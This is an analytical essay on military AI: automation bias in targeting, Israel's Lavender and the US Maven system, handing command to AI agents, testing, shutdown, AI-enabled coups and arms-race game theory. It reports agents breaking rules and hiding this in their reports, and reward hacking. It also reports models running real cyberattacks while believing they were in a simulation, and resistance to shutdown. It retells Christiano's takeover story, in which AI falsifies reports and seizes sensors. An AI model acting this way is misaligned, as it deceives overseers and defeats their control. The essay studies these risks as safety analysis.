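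Pentagon policy assumes that people and machines together will outperform either alone. Hill and Gerras grant that people have abilities machines lack, but deny that the combination must therefore be better. Sensors and drones will require decisions faster than people can make them. Each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date, and a backlog builds. An officer can then ask for help, give up or improvise. Help is unlikely to come if everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture, so Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise.

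Officers may bundle decisions, approving 20 recommendations as a single package. If each recommendation has an independent 95% chance of being right, only 36% of such packages contain no mistakes. Officers may also approve recommendations without checking them properly, or change the system's settings without permission. For example, they might mark some decisions as less urgent, allow themselves more time, ask for summaries instead of full details, or let the software handle more cases automatically. Such changes can disrupt other units that rely on the same system, and they can become routine because they solve the officer's immediate problem.

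Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems that can make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using a decision aid.

Their description of the officers is plausible, but they say little about who controls the speed of the belt. An enemy controls it when missiles are heading for a ship. An attacking military can often control it itself by striking fewer targets or starting a day later. Bundling targets can also be ordinary good command. A general who approves strikes on every railway bridge in a province knows what she has approved, but one who approves a program's list of 20 unrelated targets may not.

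### How many approvers would it take?

If $\lambda$ targets arrive each hour and each one takes $t$ seconds to review, the number of people needed on duty is

$$N = \frac{\lambda t}{3600}.$$

A thousand targets an hour is an extreme rate. As a real-world comparison, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran.

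| Review time per target | Approvers for 1,000 targets an hour | Approvers for 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 |

By March 31, the Trump administration had counted 11,000 targets struck, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. That is about one every four minutes. At that rate, fifteen people on duty at a time could have spent an hour on each target.

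Real staffs would need more people than this, because they also review targets that they end up rejecting, and because targets arrive in bunches. Keeping 167 approvers on duty around the clock takes about 500 people in three shifts, which is still few compared with the 20,000 or so soldiers in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. An army that assigned only 20 people to the same flow could give each target 72 seconds. If those 20 spent ten minutes on each, they would finish 120 targets an hour and the backlog would grow by 880 an hour.

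More approvers can clear a queue, but reviewing each target still takes ten minutes. A truck driving at 40 kilometers an hour covers almost seven kilometers in that time, compared with about 220 meters in 20 seconds. Careful review may therefore let the truck get away, but the delay matters little when the target is a building. The premise that human review removes much of the gain from AI seems right for incoming missiles and many moving targets, but mostly wrong for strikes that a staff plans in advance.

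### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known case of hurried approval involves Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used early in the Gaza war to mark suspected Hamas fighters for bombing. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published accounts by intelligence officers who had used it. One of them, whom Hill and Gerras quote, said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." According to the magazine, the officers mainly checked that the target was a man. Keating notes that they did so despite evidence that Lavender was wrong up to 10% of the time.

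The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That rule doesn't show what officers did under pressure. But the officers who described the practice were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

Another officer said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting. Reviewing them all would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty officers working eight hours a day could finish the longer review in 15 days. Ten minutes may still be too short to establish whether someone belongs to Hamas. With an error rate of 10%, about 3,600 of the 36,000 people would be on the list by mistake.

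So the 20-second approvals seem to have come from Israel's own demand for targets. A shortage of staff doesn't explain them very well, and neither does a faster enemy, since Hamas had nothing like Lavender. If the officers' accounts are accurate, Hill and Gerras are right about how people behave when they approve targets at that pace, but Gaza doesn't show that an army has to work that fast.

### An old label in Minab

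American forces used the Maven Smart System on a much larger scale in Iran. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

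On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the US government had not directly accepted blame, and by late October the Pentagon still had not published its investigation.

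Most accounts agree that American records were out of date and still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst identified the school in a 2019 note, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because their systems weren't connected. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance.

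Maven's role is less certain. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and old data. EconoTimes recounts a later Bloomberg report based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Both reports can be true, because trusting a program too much is a human mistake. Neither suggests that Maven ordered the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

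People might have bombed the school without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Extra time would have helped a reviewer in 2026 only if the reviewer had used it to look at recent images rather than rely on the old label. Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a review. The United States chose the day of the attack, so officers could probably have checked most of the first day's list beforehand.

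Software can also lead to a strike by drawing a commander's attention to a possible target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle 300 meters away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander made the decision to attack, but he might never have had to make it if the software hadn't detected the vehicle.

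Annett and Giordano (2026) describe in *Losing the Loop* how this can happen gradually. As software does more of the sorting and ranking before a person sees anything, the person moves from making decisions to supervising them, while formally keeping the same authority. They also warn that commanders may judge a strike's results using the same data that led to it. For example, a damage report that relied on the old label would have counted the school in Minab as a destroyed military building.

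### The Chinese ship

The approving officer may also not know that AI was involved. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to board the ship, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, as The Straits Times reported in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

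CNN's account relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war." Keating notes that military aircraft were already in the air. The public record doesn't show what the ship was carrying, how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but it is hard to tell without knowing whether the analyst had evidence that contradicted the chatbot.

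Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers hid their uncertainty long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident without knowing where the information came from. A commander who reads the finished report is one step further from the sources. Even with a full day to review it, long experience and the authority to refuse, the commander might not be able to tell that a key sentence began as a chatbot's guess.

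Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger in military AI is this kind of over-reliance, more than autonomy itself. The ship incident supports that view, since it involved no autonomous weapon and the Pentagon's policy on such weapons would not have applied. But someone found the mistake in time, and the hours needed to prepare a boarding operation may have helped.

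### Experiments on automation bias

Real incidents rarely show how often people go along with bad advice, because nobody counts the cases in which they refused. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones.

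In most of the real rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If half of the advice was wrong, about half of it must have agreed with their first answer, leaving them no reason to change. If they switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46% of those rounds.

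People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after advice from an AI, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Participants followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI if both were still in training.

These results don't transfer easily to a headquarters. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible. The main measure counts switches to the right answer as well as switches to the wrong one. The effect of expertise is also uncertain at the highest level, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI perfectly.

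Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. But a trained observer should do much better than 53%, and in Horowitz and Kahn's data, each extra correct practice round lowered the rate of switching by about one percentage point. There seem to be no public experiments of comparable size on serving officers who approve targets under pressure. The case of the Army War College staff officers who built on a flawed AI plan is an anecdote. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted wrong recommendations 60 to 80% of the time. The figure for officers could be well above or below that, depending on the task.

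Rejecting a machine's information can be deadly too. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he authorized them to fire. The location was wrong, and two American soldiers were wounded.

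Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, because he thinks AI can calculate but not judge. But his experience is at least as good an argument for using software to challenge human judgment. He says himself that an AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Officers learn to judge plans largely by making them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry about the loss of what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. It is partly talent, but commanders develop it through education, experience and practice in deciding for themselves. A lieutenant who joins in 2026 might be a general by 2050. If software has drafted every plan she has worked on, she could have the authority to reject a plan but little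 ability to tell whether she should.

There is some evidence of this effect in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced the software and in 22% a few months afterward. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. An officer who stops planning for ten years might lose more skill than a doctor does in a few months, or might keep skills that the doctors' task doesn't involve.

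More accurate software can make human approval a weaker check. An officer who reviews 100 targets a day from a program that is wrong 10% of the time should encounter about ten errors a day. If the program improves until it is wrong one time in a thousand, the officer will encounter about one error every ten days, and may stop looking. That is tolerable while errors stay rare, but if an enemy finds a way to deceive the program, many errors could arrive in a single morning, when officers have lost the habit of looking for them.

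Armed forces can preserve these skills by requiring practice. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators, although most will never have one. A headquarters could plan one exercise in five without AI, although those exercises would be slower and sometimes boring. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also recommend methods of command that still work without the software.

### Restoring control

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and Army and Navy air defenses. Kahn and her colleagues conclude that organizations can reduce automation bias through training, better design and better procedures. Horowitz (2026) suggests that the bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. His earlier survey gives that some support, but Annett and Giordano point out that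 a person who has watched a program be right for months may become less inclined to question it.

A military can also measure how often its approvers disagree with the software. If tests show that a program is wrong 10% of the time and approvers reject only 1% of its recommendations, at least nine in ten of the errors are getting through. A minimum rejection rate would be a bad rule, though, because officers could meet it by rejecting targets at random. A better test would be to slip known mistakes into the queue and see who catches them. Airport scanners do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Adding twenty false targets to every thousand real ones would take up only about 2% of the reviewers' time, but the system would have to make it impossible to send a false target to a weapon.

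Slower defaults would help with planned strikes. If nobody responds to a recommendation, the system should drop the target. Reviewers could write down their own assessment before they see the program's, as the participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did. Approving a site whose label is several years old could require a recent image and a second reviewer. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also propose that commanders record their reasoning and that other officers challenge it.

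All of this has a military downside. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors but also reject 5% of the sound targets, they prevent 50 mistaken strikes but also block 45 sound ones. That is clearly worth it when the mistaken targets are schools. But a government whose cities are under missile attack might disagree if the 45 rejected targets were launchers.

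The American response to Minab relies partly on more software. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, upgraded it to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. A program that compared every label with a recent satellite image might well have identified the school, and it could check all 1,000 targets for the first day. Officers would then make fewer mistakes, but they would have no more control unless they also saw the images and had time to examine them.

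## Commanding by goals when plans cannot be checked

An officer who approves individual targets still sees each one, however briefly. In a fuller handover, people would state the aims and limits of a war, and AI would do the rest. In the version described in Lacey's Small Wars Journal essay, officers and AI systems would write the commander's intent together before the war and test it in thousands of simulations. Once they loaded it into the system, it would be the only order the commander gives.

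People would still decide whether to start a war, although Lacey wants the system to defend itself without permission if an enemy attacks first. Command agents, AI programs with authority over a swarm, a region or a whole campaign, would carry out their intent. Higher agents could overrule lower ones, and the highest would have a great deal of freedom. In Lacey's example, heavy losses in the Taiwan Strait might lead them to abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere. That could mean giving up Taiwan, a decision that today would go to the president.

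### An order too long to read

Commander's intent is short today because subordinates can fill in what it leaves out. Lacey expects a version written for AI to run to tens of thousands of pages. He explains that earlier war plans didn't have to spell out every moral concern because people trusted human commanders to make moral decisions. He expects AGI to carry out its orders "ruthlessly and without moral or humane considerations" unless officers write such considerations into them.

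At two minutes a page, a general would need about 670 hours, or four months of working days, to read 20,000 pages. Lacey also wants officers to keep updating the plan as weapons and enemies change, so parts of it would be out of date before the general finished reading. If each page held one rule, there would be about 200 million pairs of rules that might conflict. Software could search them for contradictions, but then the general would rely on AI to check the order meant to control the AI.

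AI agents may also follow a rule less reliably when it appears in a long document. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. Nobody was available to grant permission. Agents told to keep going until they finished broke the rule in 8.5% of runs when the user stated it in the instruction, and in 43.6% when it appeared in an internal document. In 98.3% of the violations involving a document, the agent had already seen the rule. In a sample of these, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their excuse.

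GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1% of these runs and gpt-oss-120b in almost 90%, so better training can probably fix much of the problem. The study left out the leading closed models and tested office work, so its results may not apply to those models or to war. But Lacey's command agents would also have an urgent goal, a long rulebook and nobody to ask.

### What a general knows about a colonel

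Generals have always given orders to people they couldn't watch. A general who sends a colonel to defend a town knows he went to the same schools and learned the same doctrine she did. She has a fair idea of what he wants, probably promotion, the respect of other officers and his soldiers' safe return. He knows a massacre could put him in prison. He can call her if an order puzzles him.

An AI has some of this. It has probably read the doctrine, and may answer questions about it better than the colonel. Its motives are harder to know, because they come from training and its developers can't simply look them up. Punishment doesn't work on an AI at all. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), an Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of AI agents as a hobby, points out that an agent has "no career to end" and, in law, no guilty mind. He concludes that the commander who fields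 an agent must bear all the risk, which establishes who is to blame but doesn't give the agent a reason to behave well.

A colonel's success at hard tasks is also good evidence that he can do easy ones. This is less true of AI. Nichols cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An AI that wins a difficult war game might still make a mistake that no lieutenant would.

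In other respects an AI is easier to trust than a colonel. A military can put it through the same simulated battle a thousand times, record everything it does and correct a fault in every copy at once. But the copies also share their faults, so they may all misread the same order.

### A city that falls while the reports look fine

In 2021 Christiano wrote a short story about how people could lose control of AI while doing most things sensibly. It begins with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, design drones for defense contractors and help the Pentagon decide what to buy. Everyone expects software to direct the drones in a war, because people won't be able to follow the fighting. Nobody can assess a plan for shooting down billions of drones by reading it, so leaders judge by results, and American cities stay safe in their elaborate war games.

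In one game, however, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as corrupted communications made everything there look fine. Leaders respond sensibly by adding satellites and other sensors, penalizing any reported success that later turns out to be false, and auditing the auditors. These fixes work, but AI builds the sensors, performs the audits and designs the next round of checks, and eventually even the people in charge of the army can't understand it.

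People could still shut the machines down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can forecast the consequences well. Warnings also lose their value, because auditing programs trained to be skeptical always report a danger they can't explain, while other programs always report that all is well. Eventually the machines seize the sensors to keep every report perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

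Christiano didn't present this scenario as the most likely future. In it, alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend, is somewhat harder than he expected. Society is also more competent than he expected, and the outcome is worse.

Most of this scenario requires only that plans become too complex for leaders to check. Leaders would stop reading them, start judging by results and leave the checking to software even if every AI faithfully pursued their aims. A state would be unable to stop on its own only if it also had a rival. Misaligned AI is needed only for the fall of a city while reports remain good and for the seizure of the sensors. An ordinary fault could also lose a city, but faults would be unlikely to keep making the reports look better. So a state could go most of the way with loyal AI and come to no harm, but its leaders would see the same war games and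 reports if the AI were misaligned.

Researchers have seen the fallen city problem on a small scale. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a robotic arm trained to grasp objects using ratings from people watching through a camera. The arm instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The office agents that Lee and colleagues tested also often did not disclose in their final reports that they had broken a rule.

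CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Making an unreliable targeting system more capable usually reduces its mistakes, but if the system has learned to pursue the wrong goals, greater capability helps it achieve them. CNAS thinks war may be especially likely to expose such faults, because conditions change quickly and the enemy tries to deceive the system. As of March 2026, it said the worst behavior had appeared more in experiments than in real use.

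### One order, three bad plans

Suppose a general orders an AI, "Hold the city with the fewest losses." She wants the 200,000 people who live there to be able to stay, under their own government. She doesn't write this down, because any colonel would know it. The AI considers four plans (the numbers are invented):

| Plan | Soldiers lost | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Move everyone out and fill the city with mines | 20 | Nobody can live there for years |
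| Shell every district the enemy enters | 300 | Thousands of residents die |
| Take the troops and air defenses from three nearby towns | 400 | The enemy captures the towns |
| Defend the roads into the city | 900 | Most residents survive and can stay |

All four plans keep the enemy from taking the city. If "losses" means soldiers, the plan she wanted ranks last, and an AI that follows the order literally will choose the minefield. If she then adds that the residents must be able to stay, it will choose the shelling. If she also counts dead residents as losses, it will strip the towns. She can add the towns to the order too, but she discovered each omission only by seeing a plan that exploited it, and in a war run at Lacey's pace she wouldn't see the plans.

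Real systems have made similar mistakes on a smaller scale. CNAS (2026) describes an AI model that was told to prevent sorting errors in a list and found that deleting the list would guarantee there were none. The *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested small language models on ten commands for a security force. Some models sent several units to the east gate, as requested, but left other gates uncovered. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, made no such errors, so size alone doesn't explain them.

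A leading model would probably call the minefield absurd if asked, but it might still choose it. *WARBENCH* found gaps in every tested model's compliance with the law of war, mostly because the models failed to recognize that a legal limit applied. Disproportionate force, the fault in the shelling plan, made up 38% of the violations. Better models should recognize these limits more often. But understanding the order better wouldn't stop agents like those Lee and colleagues studied, which recognized the rule and broke it anyway. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) also describes agents that broke constraints to meet performance targets and later judged their own actions unethical.

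### Testing an AI for command

A military could try to find such faults before a war. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will search intelligence and operational data and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current methods can support promises like this. It collects 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken.

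For example, testers assume that a system stays the same until someone changes it, but an agent that remembers its work may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday. Testers also expect to learn about the whole system by testing its parts. But in an experiment the paper cites, an attacker got harmful results 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

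In one of the paper's imagined cases, an agent changes the priorities of several headquarters during a campaign. The new priorities would look the same whether the agent had responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

Lacey's proposal would be even harder to test, because he expects the system to reprogram itself during the war and perhaps become ten times as good at fighting by the end of the first day. The military would then be relying on a version it had never tested.

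Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. Testers could evaluate an agent for one role under stated conditions, examine every step it takes as well as the result, and set an expiry date for the evidence. Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agents work and did not test any agents in operations. Classified programs may also be more advanced than the public record shows.

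Agents have already exceeded their limits outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen systems installed it.

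Anthropic then replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated the attack as part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target.

These mistakes are worrying for a state that judges its AI by war games. An AI that has practiced in millions of simulated battles might treat a real one as another simulation. It might also behave well in war games because it recognizes them as tests. CNAS cites evaluations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time.

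Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents look more like the general's badly worded order than a rebellion. The problem also seems to be shrinking. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### Switching off in the middle of a war

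Leaders who suspect their AI strategist can switch it off, but in a war this may cost them a great deal. Suppose that leaving a misaligned AI in command would do harm $D$, switching it off would do harm $S$, and leaders think the probability of misalignment is $p$. They should switch it off if

$$pD > S.$$

Suppose $D$ is 100. In peacetime, the harm from a week without the AI might be 1, so a suspicion of just over 1% would justify a shutdown. During an invasion the harm might be 60, and the suspicion would have to exceed 60%. Leaders would also have worse evidence, because an order that looks insane could be a fault or a brilliant surprise. Christiano (2023) describes an extreme case, in which a government depends on its robot army while another army invades.

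An order to stop also has to reach the machines. Lacey wants command agents to travel with the swarms in case communications fail. But an agent that can keep fighting through jamming will also keep fighting if jamming blocks the order to stop. If jamming has cut off 30% of an army's 400 drone groups, 120 groups will continue. Designers could make each group stop unless it receives fresh permission every ten minutes, but then an enemy could halt the whole army by jamming it. Because small drones run out of power within about an hour, the problem is worse for robot ships and for cyber agents that have spread through an enemy's networks.

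The AI might also resist being shut down. CNAS reports that xAI's Grok 4 showed a pronounced tendency to do so in 2025, though later models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved less than earlier ones.

### Whom the army obeys

Perfect obedience is also dangerous, because it removes a check on rulers. They need soldiers to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt, Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to take part. The coup collapsed after three days.

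In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into military robots that still pass security tests. A tiny group could then seize power, even in an established democracy.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 200 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 28,500. If the coup needs only five people with access to the software, that chance is 77%. Real plotters choose their allies carefully, so the gap is probably smaller, but it would still be large.

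AI could also make coups harder, because a well-designed system would always refuse an unlawful order that frightened conscripts may obey. Forethought, the research group behind the coup paper, wants developers to adopt rules that require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties.

Such rules protect a country only if a would-be dictator can't remove them. Nichols removes built-in refusals from his own models when they get in the way of a mission. He suggests that military engineers do the same, then train the models on the law of war and have officials certify the result. Removing a refusal to discuss explosives makes sense, but engineers with that access could also remove a refusal to fire on a parliament. Generals have a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals, since an AI may reject a lawful order during a battle. A government could require people from several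 institutions to approve every change to the models, although this would slow urgent repairs.

### Limits, rival systems and fallback forces

A state can delegate to AI gradually. Nichols proposes giving about six officers each a unit of AI agents and ten people to run real missions for a year. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical attacks. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that people need to exert control before an AI asks them to approve a particular strike, because by then it is too late.

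In the city, the general could tell the AI what to achieve and also limit what it may do. It could move its drones freely, but it would need her approval to shell an inhabited district, lay a minefield or take forces from another town. These limits would stop all three bad plans. She might have thought of these limits without foreseeing the plans, because the actions they cover are large and hard to reverse. Five such requests a day, at 20 minutes each, would take less than two hours of her time, while the AI made thousands of smaller decisions at full speed.

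This seems the best answer to Lacey, at least when the enemy allows 20 minutes. But writing the limits into the order isn't enough. In the office experiments, pressure to finish increased violations most when agents could use an emergency procedure to skip approval. A lock that keeps the artillery from firing without the general's code would be safer.

A second AI could also check the plans. CNAS recommends that agencies deploying AI for sensitive work consider buying from at least two independent developers. If two checkers each miss 10% of bad plans and their mistakes are independent, 1% of bad plans will get past both. If they share half their mistakes, about 5% will. Models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes.

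A bad argument can also mislead a checker. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, though the company's newer live monitors catch such behavior reliably. *IFPV* warns that a language model checking military plans without a detailed simulation may be testing only whether the text sounds plausible.

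A reader of Christiano's story asked why an AI inspecting the others wouldn't expose them for a reward. Christiano replied that the final takeover would have to involve plans that people couldn't recognize as bad even after someone pointed out the problems. Rival systems therefore help as long as people can follow the explanation. The minefield plan would be easy to explain, but a flaw in how a million drones coordinate might not be.

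Fallback forces under human command would make it less dangerous to switch the AI off. Lacey also wants to keep a well-trained human force, partly because AGI may break down in situations outside its training data. If human-led units could hold the front for two weeks and reduce the harm from a shutdown from 60 to 20, leaders could act on a suspicion of just over 20%. A ruler would also still need these soldiers' consent. The units would need their own radios and ammunition and regular practice without the AI, and a finance minister would be tempted to cut them every year the AI worked well.

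## Whether rivalry forces states to hand over command

A government that pays for spare human-led units and slows its AI down with approvals will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. If the rival hands command to AI instead, the government may have to follow. A simple game can show how this depends partly on how badly the AI might go wrong.

### The choice as a game

Blue and Red are rival states. Each has to choose between human and AI command without knowing the other's choice. The scores below are invented, and $x$ is the harm a state should expect from faults in its own AI.

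| | Red keeps human command | Red hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps human command** | Blue 3, Red 3 | Blue 0, Red $4-x$ |
| **Blue hands over** | Blue $4-x$, Red 0 | Blue $2-x$, Red $2-x$ |

If both states hand over command, they score 2 instead of 3 even if nothing malfunctions, because neither gains an advantage and both have less time to reconsider. Someone who expects AI to make wars shorter and less bloody might put that score above 3.

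If Red keeps human command, Blue scores 3 by doing the same and $4-x$ by handing over, so handing over pays if $x$ is below 1. If Red hands over, Blue scores 0 by keeping human command and $2-x$ by following, which pays if $x$ is below 2. So the outcome depends on $x$:

- Below 1, handing over pays whatever the rival does. Both states hand over and score less than 2, though both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
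- Between 1 and 2, each state should hand over only if the other does. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual handover.
- Above 2, neither state should hand over, even if the other does.

The score of 0 may be too high. If a state that keeps human command against an AI-commanded rival would be conquered, −10 might be more realistic, and the state would then gain by following its rival for any $x$ below 12. Handing over first would still benefit it only if $x$ is below 1. So the worse human command does against AI, the wider the range of $x$ in which a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

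### Guessing the malfunction cost and the rival's choice

No government knows $x$. It is an average over everything that could go wrong, so a rare disaster can dominate it. A 1% chance of losing 100 points in a disaster adds 1 to $x$. If nothing else can go wrong, an adviser who puts the chance at 0.5% should recommend handing over command regardless of what Red does, while one who puts it at 3% should recommend never handing it over. A military would need about 300 realistic trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%, and its war games may not be realistic enough to count.

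When $x$ is between 1 and 2, Blue also has to guess what Red will do. If Red hands over with probability $q$, Blue scores $4-2q-x$ on average by handing over and $3-3q$ by keeping human command. Handing over is better if

$$q > x - 1.$$

Blue's suspicion would need to exceed 20% when $x$ is 1.2 and 80% when $x$ is 1.8.

Mistaken suspicion can therefore cause a handover that nobody wanted. Suppose both governments put $x$ at 1.5, but each wrongly believes the other puts it at 0.5. Each expects the other to hand over, so each hands over too and scores 0.5. If they had known each other's real estimates, both could have kept human command and scored 3.

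### The American strategy

American policy treats delay as the greater danger. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In the game's terms, he thinks $x$ is smaller than the loss from falling behind, but he estimated neither.

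He ordered seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology developers to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network, the system of AI agents that the Pentagon launched in June, is meant to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. Ender's Foundry, which builds simulations, is presumably named after *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy commands a real war while believing it is a simulation.

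The strategy doesn't hand over command, and people would still make the decisions that Agent Network supports. But some of its rules would make human command harder to maintain. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review, which discourages the practice without AI that keeps officers' skills up. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the public text of the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

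Hegseth wants the department to use new AI models within 30 days of their public release. But Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that approving software for military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, adds that one service doesn't have to accept another's test results, so each service may test the same model again. Congress has also required a department-wide security policy for AI and a team to set standards for testing models.

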